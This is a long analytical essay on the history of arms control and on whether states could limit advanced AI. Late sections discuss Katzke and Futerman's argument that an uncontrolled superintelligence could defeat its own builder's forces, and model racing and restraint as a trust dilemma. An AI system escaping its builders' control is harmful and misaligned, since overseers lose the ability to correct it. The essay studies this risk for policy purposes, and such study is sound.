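Few arms control talks have followed a catastrophe so closely. The Second World War had killed tens of millions of people, and everyone knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think the war helped by making Americans more willing to consider radical proposals. But the American and Soviet governments feared different things. Stalin apparently had little fear of the bomb's destructive power or of an arms race, and he thought he could catch up. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the natural lesson for the Soviets may have been never to be the weaker side again. American officials feared the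 Soviet army in Europe, and the bomb helped offset it as American troops went home. This fits Sears's view that great powers come to see common threats mainly as national ones.

Many American officials also expected to stay ahead for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought it could build one in three or four years, and it took four.

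Like Britain in 1932, the Soviet Union had weaknesses to hide. The U.S. Congress study quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought Soviet leaders counted Western ignorance of the country's real condition among their greatest assets. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two secrets to bargain with, their uranium deposits and the state of their research, and that the United States was asking them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

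Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, so clearer thinking and better diplomacy probably wouldn't have prevented it. They speculate that control might have been possible if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, or if Stalin had died in 1945. Historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

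### Eight cases and four conditions

The table scores these two failures, multiple warheads, and the five agreements against the four proposed conditions. "Disputed" means that the two governments disagreed, officials within one of them disagreed, or the evidence is mixed.

| Case | Low military utility | Verification | Shared trauma | Technological stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited** | | | | |
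| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Disputed: underground tests remained, but the Joint Chiefs wanted tests everywhere | Yes: each side could detect open-air tests | Yes: Cuban missile crisis | No: the Joint Chiefs expected to stay ahead |
| Missile defenses, 1972 | No: the Joint Chiefs wanted them | Yes: satellites | No: the Cuban crisis was ten years old | Disputed: McNamara thought nobody could win, Laird thought America could |
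| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed: little use to Washington, perhaps more to Moscow | No: Washington knew it couldn't detect cheating | No: no recent attack | Disputed: Washington saw nothing to win, but Moscow kept building |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Disputed: both sides had other nuclear weapons, but had worked hard to deploy these | Yes: inspectors and satellites | Disputed: Chernobyl alarmed both publics in 1986, but it was a reactor accident | Disputed: NATO had answered the Soviet missiles, but it isn't clear what each side expected next |
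| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes: the two largest owners had lost interest | Yes: inspectors | Yes: Iraq's gas attacks | Disputed: masks had blunted gas, but Soviet chemists were developing new agents |
| **Not limited** | | | | |
| Bombers, 1932–34 | No: air forces thought they could decide a war | No: civil aircraft and factories were convertible | Yes: air raids of the First World War | No: aircraft were improving quickly |
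| Atomic bomb, 1946 | No: Washington relied on it, and Moscow wanted one | No: Moscow wouldn't accept enough openness | Disputed: everyone knew of Hiroshima, but Stalin showed little fear of the bomb | No: America had a monopoly, which Moscow expected to end |
| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | No: they multiplied the force without new launchers | Disputed: flight tests were visible, but warheads weren't | No: no recent scare | No: America was ahead |

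None of the four conditions was necessary, because states reached at least one agreement without each of them. Verification comes closest. The only agreement without it was the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union violated from the beginning. If restraint means that both sides keep to a limit for years, the superpowers never achieved it without verification.

A condition is sufficient if states always reached an agreement when it was present. Shared trauma was not sufficient, because it was present in the case of the bomber and states still reached no agreement. Verification was not sufficient either, although the table doesn't show this because it has only one row per case. In 1959 both sides could detect atmospheric tests, yet the Soviet Union refused to ban them for four more years. Low utility may be enough for a government to give up a weapon voluntarily, as Nixon did with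 biological weapons, but it doesn't make a rival do the same.

Ten of the 32 scores are disputed, so the comparison depends heavily on how they are counted. If every disputed score counts as a yes, low utility, stalemate and verification each fit four of the five agreements. Low utility and stalemate fit none of the three failures, while verification fits one, multiple warheads. Trauma fits only three agreements and two failures. The table is therefore good reason to doubt that trauma decides the outcome, but it isn't enough to rank the other three with confidence. Verification has an advantage, because its fit with four agreements doesn't depend on counting disputed scores as yes.

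The conditions also seem to work as alternatives. Each agreement covered something the parties could verify or, in the case of biological weapons, something the United States was willing to give up whether or not the Soviets cheated. None of the failures clearly met either condition, though multiple warheads came closest.

Eight cases are too few to settle the question, especially as three of them involve the same two governments between 1969 and 1972.

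### Substitutes, leads, numbers and new leaders

States usually had another way to do the job of the weapon they limited. After 1963 they could still test nuclear weapons underground, and after 1987 they could still put missiles on ships and aircraft. They could deter an attack with long-range missiles instead of defending against one, and they had nuclear weapons in place of biological and chemical ones. But in 1946 the United States had nothing except the atomic bomb that could offset the Soviet army so cheaply. Multiple warheads were the substitute for more launchers when SALT I froze launcher numbers. The bomber is harder to classify, since navies could blockade an enemy and armies could invade it, but only bombers could reach an enemy's cities on the first day of a war.

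This explanation fits the eight cases better than any of the four conditions, perhaps because a substitute is easy to find after the fact. It overlaps with low utility, but not entirely, because a substitute can be worse or more expensive and still make a limit acceptable. A fair test would require naming the substitute before negotiations began. The explanation also implies that many limits redirect an arms race. Coe and Vaynman note that during the naval treaties, the great powers spent less on large warships while other kinds of arming continued.

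Whether one side's lead blocks an agreement depends on what the agreement would do to that lead. The desire to keep a lead was an obstacle in 1946 and again with multiple-warhead missiles, but Eisenhower wanted a test ban in 1958 partly because it would preserve America's lead. The side that is ahead favors a freeze, while the side behind refuses one and prefers abolition. In 1946, Baruch for the United States and Gromyko for the Soviet Union both proposed a world without atomic bombs, and they disagreed largely about which side would be vulnerable during the transition. Even after disarmament, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb.

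The number of parties explains less than one might expect. The 1946 negotiations and the talks on multiple warheads both failed, though only two governments really mattered in each, while almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, suggest that broad treaties work when most members would lose little by complying, and that direct bargains work better when the danger comes from one or two rivals. Most members of the chemical and biological conventions had no such weapons to give up.

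A treaty can attract many members without the states that would have to give something up, so it is more useful to count those states than to count all the members. Wan, Tefera and colleagues point out in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the 2008 ban on cluster munitions has 111 signatories, but that the United States, Russia and China aren't among them, and that both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war.

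New leaders mattered most in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. In the other cases, the link between new leaders and agreements is weak. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in power for more than two years before they agreed on the test ban. Truman became president in 1945, but the change of leader didn't help the Baruch Plan. When Hitler took power in January 1933, he probably destroyed whatever chance there was of limiting bombers.

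### What made restraint last

The naval limits lasted 14 years, the ABM Treaty 30 and the INF Treaty 31. The test ban and the biological and chemical weapons conventions are still in force. Inspections can't be the main reason some agreements lasted longer, since the test ban has lasted 63 years without any.

The agreements that ended had few members, and at least one member of each came to think the limits put it at a disadvantage. Japan wanted a navy as large as the American one. The United States worried about North Korean missiles in 2001 and Chinese missiles in 2019, and neither North Korea nor China was bound by the treaty the United States left. Treaties with nearly universal membership avoid this problem because they leave few countries outside. They may also last longer because many of their members have little to gain by leaving.

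It also helped when governments didn't treat every violation as the end of the agreement. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States stayed in the treaty and negotiated the INF Treaty before the two sides resolved the dispute in 1989. Staying risked convincing Soviet leaders that they could cheat with little penalty, but leaving would have freed them to build the missile defenses that the ABM Treaty banned.

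Wan and colleagues studied a much larger set of agreements, 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted the treaties by how the parties oversee compliance. Treaties in the strictest group give an independent body a right of access. In the second group, states report on their own compliance, and in the third they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the treaties have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

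New START, which expired in February 2026, was one of only two such agreements from the 2010s. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring system for the first time in decades. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would still respect the limits.

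Wan and colleagues argue that nothing slows the collapse of treaties that lack means of enforcement. The five agreements here don't support this very well, since the two that ended were both verified. Counting only formal oversight also leaves out what states can observe for themselves, as they do under the test ban. The figures are better evidence that rivals have largely stopped accepting inspectors. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so the exact totals may change with a closer look.

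### Can rivals with opposed aims keep an agreement?

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that conflicting goals are a more basic obstacle to arms control than verification. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to overturn it, so they can't share a goal of "stability". He sees Russia and China's growing arsenals as a means to that end, and thinks no treaty will persuade them to give up those weapons. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when states need it least. For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain but has no use for one.

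Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials expected that if the United States stayed vulnerable, the Soviet Union would have less reason to build more missiles. Instead, it carried out its largest build-up of weapons able to destroy American forces. He adds that Moscow cheated repeatedly, most recently on the INF Treaty. The Soviet biological program would be even stronger evidence for his argument.

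Egel and Vaynman had answered much of this argument four years earlier. They argue that rivals can agree to a limit as long as each expects to be better off with it than without it, even if they don't trust each other or want the same world. They add that states have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones. Their example, the INF Treaty, only partly supports this, because the talks began in a tense period but succeeded after relations had started to improve.

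The ABM Treaty is also weaker evidence than Trachtenberg suggests. The treaty limited missile defenses, and Soviet defenses stayed within its narrow limits for thirty years, apart from violations such as the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet build-up was in offensive weapons, which the treaty didn't cover, and much of it consisted of multiple warheads, which Washington had chosen not to ban. Although each government hoped the other's system would fail, both kept to the treaty because it suited them.

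Trachtenberg is more persuasive about how agreements end. Japan left the naval treaties when it set out to change the balance of power in Asia, and inspections could not have prevented that. If China now wants a much larger nuclear force for similar reasons, a cap would defeat that aim. But such aims can change, as Soviet aims did in the 1980s, and Trachtenberg does not explain how to predict when they will.

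He also quotes people who disagree with him. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, recommended separate talks with Russia and China in April 2025. Trachtenberg favors keeping lines of communication open but warns against turning discussions into negotiations. Péczeli (2024), in *The Washington Quarterly*, proposes a less ambitious kind of arms control that would manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development. That would still count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's definition, though no state would have to give up a weapon.

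## Does it matter whether the nation or humanity is said to be in danger?

Trachtenberg blames the failure of arms control on rivals' conflicting aims. The political scientist Nathan Sears put more weight on what leaders believe is in danger, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). In his 2022 dissertation, he argued that leaders of the great powers may agree to limit a technology if they see it as a threat to humanity, but that they compete for it if they see it mainly as something a rival could use against their nation, even when it endangers everyone. Sears had already warned in *Existential Security* (2020) that treating threats to humanity as national security problems could make them worse. If so, people who want a weapon restrained might increase the danger by persuading a government that it is a matter of national security.

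### Sears's theory and his cases

There is no world government to act on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to agree among themselves. The summary in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* lists three things that affect whether they agree: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can influence the government and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. In Sears's account, macrosecuritization fails when these conditions lead the great powers to fear one another more than the common danger.

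Sears's three detailed case studies were the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He also compared a longer list of threats. According to Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, he thought the great powers had come to agree on biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests). He also counted the hole in the ozone layer as at least a partial success. He considered the failures to be international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI.

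The atomic bomb fits Sears's theory, since Stalin feared American power more than he feared the bomb. Biological weapons fit it less well. Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest germ weapons program in history. He also suggests the limits on missile defenses as an example of agreement between great powers. This example is a bigger problem for the theory, because some of the American officials behind the ABM Treaty wanted stability and others wanted an advantage. If rivals can agree for such different reasons, they may not need to see a common threat to humanity.

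### What leaders said in public and in private

If Sears is right, concern for humanity should have influenced the decisions behind successful agreements, as well as the speeches about them. The table compares the speeches with the decisions for three agreements, based mostly on American records.

| Agreement | Public appeal to humanity | Public appeal to the nation | Private reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
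| Test ban, 1963 | Kennedy: "we all breathe the same air" | Kennedy: a ban "would increase our security" | Fear of nuclear war, but also isolating China and continuing to test underground |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Nixon: mankind already holds "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" | Nixon promised that an enemy who cheated would not catch the country by surprise | Nuclear weapons made germ weapons redundant |
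| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Preamble: nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind" | Nixon told Congress that "none will be stronger" than the United States | Some officials wanted stability, others wanted time to develop a better defense |

In every case, leaders publicly argued that the weapons endangered both the nation and humanity. In private, American officials talked much more about national advantage. Nixon's advisers, for example, mostly treated revulsion at germ warfare as a political problem.

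The test ban is Sears's best case of the three, though he did not make it one of his main studies. Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other privately about the danger of nuclear war right after the Cuban missile crisis. But such a war would have killed Americans and Russians first, so their letters can't show whether they feared for humanity or for their own countries.

Fear for the nation and fear for humanity may not need separating. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, shares Sears's goal but thinks states will pursue humanity's survival only if they see it as part of their own national interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of biological weapons, saying that states first dismantled their programs for national security and only later negotiated the convention.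 That is true of the United States but not of the Soviet Union. They also say that Washington acted to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries, a claim the 1969 minutes support only weakly.

Still, their general point seems right. A government that fears a weapon or a war can protect its own nation by agreeing to a limit, while one that mainly fears its rival will want to be better armed. So what leaders fear may matter more than whose survival they say is at stake.

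### Is the theory circular, and whom does it serve?

Sears built part of his conclusion into a definition. He says macrosecuritization fails when someone with a legitimate claim to speak warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way out, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger. It would be circular to say that this failure causes states to do too little. Evidence could test the claim that national securitization comes first and causes the weak response. The definition also doesn't clearly cover a government that reduces a danger to everyone for selfish reasons.

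Scholars also disagree on what counts as success. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Sears treated the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a success, even though the states that already had them kept them.

A skeptic could explain most of his list without mentioning framing. The great powers gave up little by opposing the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and the United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But abolishing nuclear weapons or quickly giving up fossil fuels would have required major sacrifices from the great powers. Perhaps leaders talk about humanity when restraint requires little sacrifice, and otherwise talk about the nation.

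But interests aren't fixed. Gorbachev accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused, partly because he had a different idea of what threatened his country. Sears's theory also allows for interests, since the balance of power and the aims of domestic groups help determine which argument leaders accept. Framing is then partly a result of other causes, and Sears would need to show that it has an effect beyond theirs.

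In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt, on political grounds, that a way of thinking developed around the state, with its enemies and emergency powers, can simply be applied to the whole species. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and it will probably be whoever is already powerful. They warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity" and of emergency measures that could extend to surveillance of the entire planet.

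The history of arms control gives some support to the suspicion that states invoke a danger to humanity to serve their own interests. Baruch opened his speech in 1946 by telling delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", then presented a plan whose order of steps favored the United States. France and China complained that the test ban also favored the powers that proposed it. But a danger can be real even when those who warn of it have selfish motives, and the ban did reduce fallout in countries that had no say in it.

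The referent object can also be civilians, rather than the nation or humanity. The political scientist Neil Cooper argued in 2011 that campaigners who stigmatized landmines and cluster munitions were securitizing those weapons. The more common view is that they took the subject away from security officials and made it a humanitarian one. In Cooper's view, they presented the weapons as so dangerous to civilians that the usual military arguments for keeping them no longer counted, and an outright ban was the exceptional measure. The bans of 1997 and 2008 left armies free to use other explosives that also kill civilians.

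These campaigns show that an appeal on behalf of people in general can produce a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Landmines were as cruel as before, so these withdrawals are fairly good evidence for Sears's view that fear of an enemy can override concern for people in general.

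### When the warning comes too late

Agreement that a technology threatens humanity may come only after states depend on it. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall (2026) explains how this happened with the atomic bomb. In the 1940s many scientists and politicians called for international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and budgets depended on the bomb, and removing it had become difficult and expensive.

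Rendall also points out that nuclear weapons are widely thought to make major wars rarer but the worst possible war far more destructive. If, for illustration, deterrence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the risk would be about 4 percent over a president's four-year term and about 63 percent over a century. Every leader can reasonably hope to leave office before the disaster, and most of the people who would bear the risk can't vote yet. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems.

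Unlike Sears's theory, this explains why leaders may keep a weapon that they sincerely believe threatens humanity. The danger in any one year looks tolerable, and the benefit is immediate. Rendall thinks AI might follow the same pattern. If so, it would matter a great deal whether governments reached an agreement before their economies and armed forces came to rely on AI.

### How people describe the danger from AI

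In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The danger described is clearly to humanity. But the statement proposes no particular measure, so people who disagreed widely on other questions could sign it.

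Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which codes appeared together. They distinguish between describing something as a threat, which means identifying an enemy and calling for urgent, exceptional measures, and describing it as a risk, which means pointing to conditions that could cause harm and calling for precautions.

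Most of the technical texts described a danger to humanity. Government texts focused on the nation but differed in tone. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times.

| Share of all coded passages | National security commission, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
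| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The contrast is large, but a commission on national security could hardly avoid writing about rivals and armies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think each body's mandate shaped its language. That supports the skeptic's view that framing follows interests, at least inside a bureaucracy. The texts are also all American, so they can't show whether Chinese officials describe AI differently.

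Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI as a national security matter in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years, and wrote that "the United States must win." He thought the government would have to take over the work in a secret national project. He also thought the technology was dangerous, and argued that the United States could spend perhaps six months making it safe if it led China by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two.

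Gideon Futerman, a researcher who draws on Sears, replied that the essay would help to create the race it predicted. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found that only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity and three described the race with China. His most important argument is that once officials believe the nation's survival depends on being first, they will find it very hard to slow down, even if they are far ahead. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, continued after the German effort it was meant to beat had failed.

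Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the plan depends on China not attacking before the United States finishes, and on an American government that cares enough about safety to use up its lead on safety work. Both objections are strong. But neither Rendall et al. nor Futerman can show that an appeal to humanity would persuade Washington and Beijing to stop, and Aschenbrenner's supporters can fairly ask what happens if only one of the two stops.

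Futerman has since argued partly from national interest, as Aschenbrenner does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and that the United States can avoid one without abandoning its national interests. On Lewis-Jones's view, this is the kind of argument to use, since officials who accept it would change their minds about the danger while still putting their country first.

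### Official language in 2026

American officials mostly talk about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people across most tasks. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", and in September 2026 President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race.

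Chinese official language is more universal. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity." It also opposed blocs that stop other countries from developing AI. This obviously referred to American chip controls, so the appeal to humanity also served a national interest.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not obviously appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks almost all of the talk of a race originated with people linked to the United States, and technology companies lobbying against regulation have promoted it. But China's public restraint is weak evidence of its plans, as the Soviet record on germ weapons suggests. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

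National security arguments can help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US government that makes companies guard their most advanced models against Chinese theft. The same precautions would make it harder for terrorists to get the models. A government that feared AI-designed diseases at home might require safeguards that also protected other countries. But if it mainly feared losing to China, it would be more likely to build military AI quickly and less likely to accept a shared limit.

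### What would show that framing changed a policy?

Showing that a perceived danger to humanity influenced a decision takes more than speeches, because leaders choose their words to suit decisions they have already made. Better evidence would be papers written before the decision in which officials, with no audience to impress, gave that danger as a reason to accept a disadvantage. The decision would also have to be hard to explain in other ways, such as by the weapon's low value or a wish to preserve a lead. The evidence would be stronger if officials' view of the danger had changed while the technology and the rival's strength had not.

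Biden's executive order shows how hard this is to establish for AI. The order came in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, and required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. But ChatGPT and its successors had also alarmed officials by then, and the order mostly dealt with ordinary regulation and national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that other industries, such as aviation, face similar requirements without anyone declaring an emergency. They think governments would probably need securitization to justify stronger measures, such as registering and controlling every AI system above a certain capability.

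Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Neither the technology nor China's position had changed overnight, so the cause was the change of president. That fits Sears's emphasis on leaders' beliefs. But Trump also brought different supporters and a general dislike of regulation, and we can't separate their influence on the revocation from that of his view of the danger.

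The test would be clearer if a U.S. president accepted a limit on advanced AI while advisers still expected the United States to win the race, or if a Chinese leader accepted a limit that left China behind.

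## Is advanced AI something states could afford to limit?

A president who expected to win the AI race would find a limit easier to accept if winning were worth little. Nixon gave up biological weapons largely because they were worth little. What officials are now buying, ordering and writing suggests that they value AI very highly. But a treaty wouldn't have to cover all of AI, and states could give up some parts much more easily than others.

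### What armed forces do with AI

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports and suggests targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

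According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the air campaign hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) a day. A heavy civilian user might use 250,000 a day, so Maven's peak matched the use of about 80,000 such people. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his biggest fear was now whether the department could keep up with demand, rather than the adversary.

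Official US documents also show a growing commitment to military AI. In March a Pentagon memo promised Maven stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Donald Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

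This evidence doesn't prove that AI wins wars. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) notes that Iran was still attacking American forces nine months later, and that by July the US commander had reportedly run short of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 people by O'Connor's count and at least 175 by Breaking Defense's. Reports blamed outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. But disappointing results make a limit more likely only if officials change their minds about AI. In the 1930s, air forces overrated the bomber, and governments refused to give it up.

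Weaker countries also benefit from advanced AI. An adversary linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Such uses give the leading powers a reason to control who can use their models, but not to give the models up.

A broad limit on AI would also have economic costs. The United States could scrap its Pershing missiles without affecting banks or hospitals, but a broad limit on AI would affect both. In 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people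 at most tasks. A government that believed this would regard a limit as a large economic sacrifice even if it had no enemies.

### Is AI a weapon at all?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". Most of its uses are commercial, and even armed forces use it mostly for things other than weapons. It has no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. Its value rises gradually, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set common standards, such as the one for civil aviation.

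They are right about AI as a whole, and even *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues for a treaty on superintelligence, concedes that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. But their objections concern the system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and most arms control has been less ambitious. Lamberth and Scharre point out that European powers signed agreements on gas, submarines, aircraft and bullets between 1868 and 1936 without trying to restrict chemistry or the combustion engine.

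Lamberth and Scharre's most useful precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but does not limit how powerful a laser may be, so armies can keep lasers for other purposes. States could prohibit particular uses of AI in the same way.

A limit on capability is harder to design, because if value rises gradually there is no obvious place to set the limit. But negotiators have set thresholds on continuous scales before, such as 35,000 tons for battleships and a range of 500 kilometers for missiles, though neither figure marked a sharp change in the weapon. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

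In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) support arms control for military AI but doubt that the time is right, because private companies lead the work and the technology is digital and may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. For now, they suggest exchanging information to build confidence. Their worry about speed seems justified, since negotiators took two decades to ban chemical weapons.

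### Three things a treaty could limit

| What states would give up | Value to the owner | What they would keep | Low utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons | Small, if some weapons would survive a surprise attack | AI for warning and planning | Mostly yes |
| Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator | High, though it varies with the weapon | Strikes that a person approves, including on targets AI suggests | No |
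| Systems far more capable than people | Anything from enormous to ruinous | Present systems and their military uses | Depends on whether leaders expect to control them |

Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself would save a few minutes, but a country with missiles hidden on submarines doesn't need those minutes, because it can still retaliate after an attack. According to *Nuclear command and control*, a senior US defense official said in February 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop" remained the department's policy. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing international consensus on this principle, but no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to it.

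Promising to keep launch decisions in human hands would be a sacrifice for some states. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating these decisions, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The promise would also leave a lot of room for AI to influence launch decisions, as long as a person made them. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of options written by an algorithm and overlook better ones.

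Autonomous weapons are worth more, partly because they can keep working when an enemy jams the link to an operator. During contract talks in February, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control such weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

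The quarrel was partly about who decides, and a government might refuse a condition from a supplier that it would accept in a treaty that also bound China. Still, there is little sign that the Pentagon thinks it could do without autonomous weapons. Any treaty would also have to define them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the term has no settled meaning.

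### Is a superintelligence nobody can control worth having?

An army has little use for a germ that will infect its own soldiers. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, though without the comparison to germs. The paper starts from two premises that supporters of a race already accept. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

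A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. Katzke and Futerman also think the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere. A sudden jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a race draws researchers away from that work. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall.

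A leader who rejects the first premise has no reason to accept the argument. If AI improves gradually and rivals stay close behind, it looks more like other valuable technologies, and governments have the usual reasons to compete. The second premise is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

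Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that cares about survival and still builds a superintelligence. Suppose the United States is 90 percent sure it can control one. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and considers that as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and waiting carries 20 percent, so it builds. An agreement would make waiting the safer choice if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

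They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. Because restraint requires so little trust, even mediocre monitoring might be enough.

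That result depends on the lone winner's payoff of 2, which is low because winning is assumed to be nearly as bad as an open race. In the table, a controlled victory is instead worth 20 and an uncontrolled one is worth nothing. The other numbers stay the same, although a real leader would probably revise them too.

| Leader's estimate of the chance of keeping control | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
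|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | More than 11% |
| 30% | 6 | More than 20% |
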